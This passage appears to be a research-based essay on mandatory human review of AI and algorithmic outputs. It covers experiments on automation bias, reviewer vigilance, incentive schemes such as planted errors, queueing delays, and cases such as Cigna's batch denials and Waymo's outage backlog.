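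*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people read statements about events such as car accidents and decided which ones were lies. Each statement came with a verdict attributed to an AI system, and the participant had the final say. The system was fictitious, and the researchers knew which statements were true, so they could set its accuracy at 89% for one group and 54% for the other.

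Loconte and colleagues scored both the people and the system by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5, and the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The better system alone scored 0.90, while the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. People who saw the worse system scored 0.57, about the same as the system's 0.54. Nobody judged the statements without AI help, but Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary people did no better than chance. On that evidence, people who saw the better system's verdicts probably did much better than they would have alone, but still missed a good part of the benefit it offered.

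Most of the damage came from people's reluctance to call anyone a liar. When the system labeled a statement a lie, they moved its rating about 19 points toward "true" on a 100-point scale, and they moved it further when the system was more confident. When the system labeled a statement true, they moved the rating only about 5 points toward "lie". This reluctance can be decent and sensible in real life, because false accusations do harm and most people tell the truth most of the time, but half the statements in this experiment were lies. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than hesitant ones. Participants therefore lost less by discounting confidence than they might with a real system.

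An earlier experiment with a real classifier had a similar result. Loconte and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) tested a machine-learning system that detected lies with 69% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

### Doctors working with chatbots

Doctors have far more relevant knowledge than students guessing maths scores, and the trials with doctors are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues built GPT-4 into a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and pointed out where they disagreed. Cohen reports the scores from the 2026 trial in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases,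 study finds*. In both trials, the doctor gave the final answer.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| 2026: diagnosis and next steps | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

In the 2024 trial, access to the chatbot hardly helped, and doctors who had it did far worse than the chatbot alone. In the 2026 trial, doctors with access came close to matching it. The 2026 trial had doctors work in a much more structured way, which is a plausible reason for the improvement. But the cases, the scoring and the doctors also differed, so the results don't show that GPT-4 became easier to work with.

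In the 2026 trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a gap that could be chance. Seeing the AI's answer and then deciding is the closest of these arrangements to mandatory review. Doctors who worked this way scored about two points lower than the AI alone, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Review therefore did little or no measurable harm, but there was no sign that it improved on the AI's answers.

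The AI was a poor independent check on the doctors. Cohen reports that when the AI went second, it listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Its designers had told it to reason independently. Still, after doctors saw its response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In another trial from the Stanford-led group, doctors made treatment decisions, such as whether to biopsy a suspicious lung mass at once or take more images first. Forty-six doctors used the chatbot, and another 46 used only internet searches and medical references. The doctors with the chatbot did better than those without it. They did about as well as the chatbot alone, but the margin of error on that comparison was wide enough to hide a gap of seven points in either direction.

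All three trials used written cases, so the doctors, like those in the Boston study, could not learn anything from the patient that the AI didn't know. The trials also used a model several generations old, and it is unclear whether doctors would keep up with a newer one.

### When child-welfare workers caught bad scores

The best evidence for human sign-off comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which reports to investigate. The tool scores each report, using public records to predict how likely the child is to end up in foster care within two years. For a time, the fault fed the tool wrong data, and some workers saw wrong scores. This created an unplanned test of whether reviewers notice when the tool is wrong.

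*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override its recommendation.

Workers in the same county also narrowed a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the tool's limitations. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) contrasts this research with evidence that judges' overrides can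 put Black defendants at a disadvantage, so human discretion doesn't reliably make decisions fairer.

These studies don't settle whether workers are more accurate than a properly working tool. De-Arteaga and her co-authors counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, but even the correct score could have been a bad guide to the child's safety. A narrower racial gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes either, because some children who needed help may have lost an investigation, while some families may have escaped a needless one. The fault does show that workers caught one kind of error, where the tool had bad data and they had other ways to learn the truth.

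### Why the results differ

That last condition probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The child-welfare workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. The lie-detection participants had only the statement and the students had only a short profile, so they could check the AI only against their own hunches. Angelova and her colleagues describe a similar result from Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

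Extra information isn't enough, however. All 62 bail judges had reports with many facts that the algorithm didn't use, and most of the judges would have done better to ignore those facts. The better judges seem to have known which facts mattered.

The quality of the score also matters, and it can change even when the algorithm doesn't. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States and found that officers often shape a risk score before a judge sees it. In Virginia, for example, a defendant counts as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he counted off-the-books work because he thought the point was whether the person had a structured day. Another officer might not count it, so two defendants in the same circumstances can get different scores. A study that compares "the algorithm alone" with a judge is therefore partly comparing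 one official's judgment with another's.

Finally, reviewers can change the results only when they override the system. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a risk tool for prison inmates in Catalonia whose users agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though most of the inmates it flags as likely to reoffend do not reoffend. With so few overrides, sign-off could raise or lower the tool's overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often disregard the advice, so a more accurate algorithm would not by itself produce much better decisions while judges have the final say.

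## Why reviewers catch fewer errors as the AI improves

The reviewer in the earlier examples caught half of the AI system's errors, whether the system was wrong in 4% of cases or 1%. Real reviewers would probably catch a smaller share as the system improves, because they have more reason to trust it and each check is less likely to find an error. A hospital that measured its reviewers' catch rate with an old system therefore can't assume the same rate with a better one.

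### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the scan looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but it was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

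| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to a hospital, where a system that failed on 12 of 40 scans would soon be withdrawn. A better system might mislead people even more often when it fails, since they would have had less warning. But radiologists may look more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the result.

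### Long watches and rare errors

Attention also fades over time. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the problem because wartime radar operators were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

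Trained specialists may stay accurate for longer than volunteers watching a dial. In England, two people read each screening mammogram. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, they will be least accurate on the same women's scans. In a trial with nearly 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order, which made no difference to the number of cancers found. Fatigue may therefore matter less for reviewers who set their own pace and can take breaks.

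The effect of rarity is better established. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools on a cluttered screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, largely because they gave up searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect nearly disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches, such as for weapons in X-rays of bags, people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers.

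Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a clinic's ordinary work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Someone reviewing an AI system is looking for its mistakes, which are rare targets. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, its reviewer is in roughly the same position as Wolfe's volunteers in the harder condition. She also has the AI's confident answer in front of her, which shapes what she expects to see.

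### Why even a perfectly attentive reviewer would catch less

Some of this decline is sensible. When errors are rare, an output that looks a little odd is probably still correct, so a reviewer needs stronger evidence to override it.

Suppose she could put her suspicion of each output on a scale. Correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and she overrides whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. There are only two possible answers. To leave as few errors as possible, she should override only when the output is more likely to be wrong than right. That puts her threshold at about 2.6 when the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and at about 3.3 when it is wrong in 1%. For 10,000 cases, the results are:

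| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 111 of 400 (28%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Correct answers she makes wrong | 46 | 5 |
| Net errors prevented | 65 | 5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in both columns, but her catch rate falls by almost two-thirds. Her false reversal rate also falls, so her review still does slightly more good than harm, though it does very little of either.

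If she became more suspicious of the better system, she would catch more of its errors but increase the total number of wrong answers. As with the tumour scans earlier, that could still be worthwhile. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, her best threshold drops to about 1.8, and she catches 58% of the errors while spoiling about 360 correct answers. Reviewers therefore need to know how bad each kind of mistake is, not just that they should be vigilant.

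### The price of attention

Checking takes effort, which an employer usually can't observe. Suppose a proper check costs a reviewer the equivalent of $1 in effort, and she earns a bonus only when she catches an error. If the AI makes errors in a share *e* of cases and a proper check catches a share *s* of those errors, the bonus must be at least 1/(*e* × *s*) dollars to make checking worth the effort. With *s* at 50%, the minimum bonus rises from $50 to $200 as *e* falls from 4% to 1%.

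That scheme need not cost the employer more, because it pays the larger bonus less often and the average is still $1 a case. But someone has to establish that the AI was wrong each time, and reviewers will challenge too many correct outputs unless there is a penalty for mistaken overrides.

It is simpler to pay for correct final results, and then the cost does rise steeply. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by only *e* × *s*, so the reward for each correct result must also be $50 or $200. The employer now pays it on nearly every case, including all those that would have been correct if the reviewer had done nothing. For 10,000 cases, and assuming that she never spoils a correct answer:

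| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | $490,000 | $1,990,000 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 50 |
| Cost per error corrected | $2,450 | $39,800 |

Cachon and his Wharton colleague Hamsa Bastani call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, a worker can rely on a nearly perfect AI with minimal effort, and halving the AI's error rate doubles the pay needed to prevent this. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, even where a person and an AI together would produce the best results, a rational manager might delay using the better system, run it without people and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues had also found that a firm may invest less in making its AI reliable so that its workers make an effort.

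Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker chooses how hard to check, and more effort catches more errors but is more burdensome for her. If her pay depends only on whether her final answers are correct, the cost of keeping her checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *e*, approaches zero. This holds for simple payment per correct answer, prizes for a perfect record, and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. For schemes more complex than simple payment, however, the proven minimum cost rises only with the logarithm of 1/*e*. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, that minimum grows by about 43% as *e* falls from 4% to 1%, while under simple payment it quadruples.

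The result also depends on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that workers care only about money and effort, whereas many doctors check because they care about the patient. The second is that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine anyone. If the employer could fine the reviewer $200 for each error she let through, a wage of about $2 a case would be enough to keep her checking the better system. Few people would accept a job with fines a hundred times the wage for a case, but the fear of a lawsuit or a lost licence may have a similar effect.

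There is some field evidence that better AI reduces reviewers' effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. According to Harvard D3, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, and they assessed applicants more accurately than recruiters with the better AI.

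Reviewers don't all stop checking at the same point. With a bonus of $100 per catch and the same $1 of effort, a reviewer who catches half of the errors has reason to keep checking until *e* falls below 2%, while one who catches a fifth has reason to stop at 5%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows more generally that small differences in people's ability to spot errors can lead to abrupt differences in how they work, even if nobody is biased towards the machine. A department's average catch rate could therefore hide several people who have stopped checking.

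### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A reviewer who has relaxed because the AI is good may not notice when it stops being good. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but edited its advice so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something had gone wrong.

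In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, nine points below the AI alone, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers. In the last block, every AI output was wrong, and the physicians caught 58% of the errors and accepted the rest. Half of the physicians had classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice, and their accuracy at that stage did not fall significantly across the four blocks. From the second block onwards, physicians with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than this unaided baseline.

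Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is a popular remedy for automation bias, because it makes them think first. It didn't help here. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. But the two groups did about equally well overall, so it is safer to conclude that judging first made no difference than that it did harm. Schlicker and colleagues noticed that physicians became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were no less accurate. They tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more than they doubted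 the AI.

The experiment probably made the fault easier to notice in one respect, because the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. A fault that affected one case in 50 would be much harder to detect. But the physicians, like those in the Boston study, couldn't examine the patient, which may have made the fault harder to notice.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some reviewers approve a program's output too quickly to have checked it. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported these figures from internal documents in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A program called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and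 flagged those that didn't match Cigna's list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending three minutes on each would take 15,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program sped up payment for routine tests, matched codes by a simple process without AI, and ran after patients had received treatment, so it denied nobody care. If a code mismatch settles whether Cigna should pay, a doctor would add little by reading the file. But then the doctor's signature isn't evidence that anyone exercised medical judgment, and a patient who relied on it could still face a bill. Any organisation with mandatory review could test for this problem by recording how long approvals take. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that reviewers aren't checking carefully, although slow approvals don't prove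 that they are.

### Planting errors

To keep screeners alert, airports routinely add pictures of guns and knives to X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener whether she spotted them. Yin and colleagues propose the same approach for people who check AI outputs. The employer puts a deliberate error into a small share of cases and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects.

Planting errors keeps checking worthwhile for the reviewer however good the AI becomes. In the dollar example, suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of cases. With *s* at 50%, a bonus of $40 per planted error caught covers the reviewer's effort even if the AI never fails. Over 10,000 cases, she would catch 250 of the 500 planted errors and earn $10,000. Rewarding correct results from the better system would take $1,990,000. The employer also learns her catch rate, which is otherwise hard to measure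 because nobody knows how many real errors she missed.

Planting errors in the AI's outputs also makes errors less rare. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, planting errors in another 5% raises the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees to about 6%. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, led people to miss fewer rare targets afterwards.

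The main danger is that reviewers become too suspicious. Suppose planting errors raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% and the false reversal rate from 0.5% to 1%. If the AI is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 30 more real errors but wrongly reverse about 50 more correct answers. The employer should count false reversals as well as catches. It must also intercept the 250 planted errors that the reviewer missed before they reach a patient or a claimant.

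The planted errors also have to look like real ones. Otherwise, reviewers can pick them out, earn the bonus and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes that people have corrected. Such mistakes are realistic, but a very good system produces few of them, and they don't prepare reviewers for a new kind of failure.

### Paying for effort and making checks cheaper

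Employers could instead reward people for working a case out themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why people might otherwise accept an AI's answer when their own would more likely be correct. Suppose a correct answer pays six pence and working it out takes effort worth one penny. Someone who would be right 85% of the time expects 5.1 pence from her own answer, or 4.1 after subtracting the effort. She gains more by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time, which earns her 4.2 pence on average.

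Researchers tested two bonuses with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. One group could earn a bonus on any image they solved themselves, another could earn it only on images where the AI had low confidence, and a third had no bonus. All three groups could earn the same maximum.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
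| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses changed participants' behavior much more than their results. Some participants chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the money, most often when every image carried a bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but one extra correct answer moved a participant's score by about four points, so a one-point difference between groups of 60 could easily be chance. The targeted bonus raised accuracy more on images where people tend to beat the AI, from 50% to 57%. But people in that group also worked more slowly and, judging by the averages, got about one fewer image right in five minutes than people with no bonus.

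Making each check easier may work better than paying more for it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for courts that decide debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case, which averages 55 pages, and must check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Their tool gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on, so reviewers can go straight to the evidence.

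In a trial by Worledge and colleagues with 66 law students, those with an AI tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents. This comparison doesn't show whether the students improved on the tool's own recommendations, because a student who accepted every recommendation from an accurate tool would also have become faster and more accurate.

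Faster checks also only partly offset the effect of rarer errors. If a check takes 26% less effort, the bonus needed for each catch falls from $200 to $148 when the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. A check would have to take a quarter of the original effort to bring the bonus back to $50. Highlighting passages may reduce effort that much for some errors, such as a misread date. It helps much less when the tool has overlooked a document, because the reviewer still has to search the whole file to find it.

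## Delay, backlogs and the use of scarce expertise

Under mandatory review, every output has to wait until a reviewer is free. The wait can be long even when reviewers have enough time overall, because cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others.

Suppose a department can review 100 cases a day on average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, arrivals and checking times both vary at random, and the mean time from a case's arrival to its approval is

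mean time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

| Cases arriving per day | Mean time to clear a case | In eight-hour working days | Average number of cases in the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 day | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 day | 1 hour 36 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 8 hours | 99 |

The check takes about five minutes in every row, and the rest is waiting. Reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one. If 20 extra cases arrive one morning, a department with 80 arrivals a day has enough spare capacity to clear them in about a day, while one with 99 needs about 20 days. Above 100 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 110 it grows by 10 cases a day, so after 50 working days a new case has 500 others ahead of it and waits a week.

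Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that shows how much uneven checking times affect waits. If every check took exactly five minutes, cases would wait half as long for a reviewer as they do in the table. A few very long checks would lengthen the average wait, because they hold up all the cases behind them.

### Why better AI can lengthen the queue

Reviewers have to check correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so a more accurate AI system doesn't necessarily reduce their work. Suppose a department can review 100 cases a day, and a new system cuts the error rate from 4% to 1% but drafts so quickly that the department receives 95 cases a day instead of 80. In a simple queueing model, the average time to clear a case, including waiting, rises from 24 minutes to 96. To get back to 24 minutes, the department would need capacity for 115 cases a day, and the easiest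 way to reach that is to check less carefully.

Better output saves some time because fewer errors get past review and need repair later. Bartolucci and Vivo include these repairs in their model. In one of their examples, a case takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, and 15% of cases later need repairs that average about two hours and 20 minutes. That comes to 51 minutes of human time per case, a saving of only nine minutes, even though drafting with AI takes almost no human time. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing and repairing its work takes less time than doing the work by hand.

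Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how a rational reviewer would respond to a long queue. Each minute she spends on one output delays all the others, so she reads closely only when an output looks especially risky. In an example with assumed numbers, risky outputs become more common, the queue grows, and her threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Under mandatory review, she would still have to sign the outputs below the threshold, and would do so without reading them.

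### Three costs of a reviewer's time

The earlier condition for when review is worthwhile used a single cost per case, *c*, which can include the harm from waiting, the reviewer's pay, and the value of the work she would otherwise have done.

In an invented example, a small hospital has one radiologist, who spends two hours a day approving 40 routine X-ray reports from an AI system. She is paid $400 for that time. Patients get their reports a little later, which costs them $5 each in worry and inconvenience, or $200 in total. In those two hours she could have done four biopsies, and an earlier result is worth $500 to each of those patients, or $2,000 in total.

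If the hospital can hire another radiologist for $400 a day, the biopsies go ahead and review costs $600 a day, or $15 a report. If there is nobody to hire, the lost biopsies are by far the largest cost. The hospital shouldn't also count its current radiologist's pay, because it would pay her either way. Review then costs $2,200 a day, or $55 a report, and is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm. A manager who counted only her pay would put the cost at $10 a report. Radiologists' time is scarce enough that saving it is one of the main reasons for testing AI in breast screening.

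When cases are urgent, delay can be the most harmful effect of mandatory review, and most of the delay caused by reviewing one case may fall on other people's cases. In the department shown in the table, going from 80 to 81 arrivals a day raises the average number of cases in the department by about a quarter of a case, while going from 95 to 96 raises it by five.

### A company that doubled its output

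Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are merged into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

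The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. But the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
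| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers still did some careful work. The published figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company handled the rest by letting more changes through without human review, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically.

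Even so, careful review remained slower than before. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment had previously taken at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down slightly from 91%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. If the missing reviews had been catching many obvious faults, reversals would probably have risen. He and colleagues therefore see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they say these measures miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code, so they can't rule out slower damage. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and where developers chose when to start using AI. The results don't show that the company could safely drop human review, or that other firms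 would double their output.

Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for AI-written changes, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, possibly because the agents' changes were smaller and more focused. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

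Automated reviewers may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, pull requests from bots increased in number and size.

### Three times the volume, half the errors

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that growing volume can overwhelm human reviewers however accurate AI becomes. He reasons that reviewers can keep up only while the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each stays within their available time. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years.

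There is some evidence that AI adds to reviewers' workload and that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. He also cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

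Naito then considers a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. If it wrongly approved 20 of 1,000 applications before, it now wrongly approves 30 of 3,000, so total harm rises by half even though each decision is more reliable.

The arithmetic is right if the average error does as much harm as before, but it leaves out the benefits of making 2,970 correct decisions instead of 980. Some of the new applications may be for valuable medicines. Where AI outputs replace decisions that people would have made anyway, the volume needn't rise, and halving the error rate halves the harm. Naito limits his argument to fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can show whether it is correct, such as patents, court filings and scientific papers. He excludes diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff because the hospital controls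 its caseload.

Naito also assumes that responsibility for errors must stay with a person or an organisation, not the AI. He concludes that if one AI system checks another, someone must verify the checker's work too, which returns the burden to a human reviewer. That doesn't follow, because a laboratory director can be responsible for a machine's blood counts without recounting the cells in each sample. She can test the machine, check some of its results and accept the blame when it fails. An organisation can also pay for the harm its system causes without having someone approve each output. Naito himself lists changing who is accountable as a possible long-term remedy. His limit applies in full only where an institution insists that responsibility requires a personal check of every case.

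### When many cars ask at once

A department can have plenty of capacity on an average day and still fail when a single event sends it many cases at once. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The car can reject the worker's advice, but it waits for an answer, so these requests affect timing in the same way as mandatory review. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

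According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some traffic lights were out by noon without causing the cars notable trouble. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55. The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 Waymo cars that had been in the affected area. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of them involved dark traffic lights, so the total overstates the number caused by the wait for confirmation.

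The stops still did serious harm. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That may be enough when cars run into trouble independently, but if one in ten of the 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, the 83 requests would have been more than the worldwide team could answer at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that the cars could also block one another, so freeing one might require moving another first.

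Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said it didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests, which it said it had introduced out of caution when its service was smaller. It now tells cars when an area has lost power so that they ask less often. Hiring more staff for outages would have left much of that capacity idle on normal days.

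Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers stopped a car from making a mistake, which outsiders can't easily find out. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, according to Senator Ed Markey, none of the seven companies he questioned disclosed how often their remote workers intervene.

### When delay is useful

Delay can also prevent harm. If an AI system is about to delete records, demolish a building or send money abroad, a pause gives someone time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. This is a good reason to slow down irreversible actions, as long as waiting does little harm and someone is likely to learn something useful in the meantime.

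But the delay from a review queue is poorly suited to this purpose. Its length depends on how busy the queue is, regardless of how dangerous the action is, and nobody may look at the case until the wait is over. Naito proposes a more deliberate use of waiting. An institution would delay people who submit unusually many or complex documents, to discourage floods of them, while protecting their filing dates and giving priority to urgent types of case.

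An institution can also impose a fixed waiting period without requiring a reviewer to approve every case. Suppose an AI system decides to stop 10,000 people's benefits, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. The office sends each person a notice and keeps paying for two more weeks. If 400 people object, including 60 of the 100, staff can examine 400 cases instead of 10,000 and still correct up to 60 errors. The reviewer in the earlier examples, who caught half the errors, would have corrected 50 after checking all 10,000. But the other 40 people would wrongly lose their benefits, and they may be the ones who were too ill to open the letter or couldn't understand it.

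## Failures that case-by-case review can catch and average accuracy hides

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims, 2% of them from people whose earnings change from week to week and the rest from people with regular pay. It gets 60% of the first group's claims wrong, but only 1% of the second group's. A caseworker deciding alone would get 12% wrong in both groups.

| | Claims | Errors by the AI | Errors by a caseworker |
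|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 9,800 | 98 | 1,176 |
| Irregular pay | 200 | 120 | 24 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 218 (2.2%) | 1,200 (12%) |

Anyone who compared only the overall error rates would let the system work alone, and most people with irregular pay would get the wrong decision. Reapplying probably wouldn't help, because the system would still have the weakness that caused the first error. The safety case for mandatory review is that a person who looks at every claim will also look at theirs.

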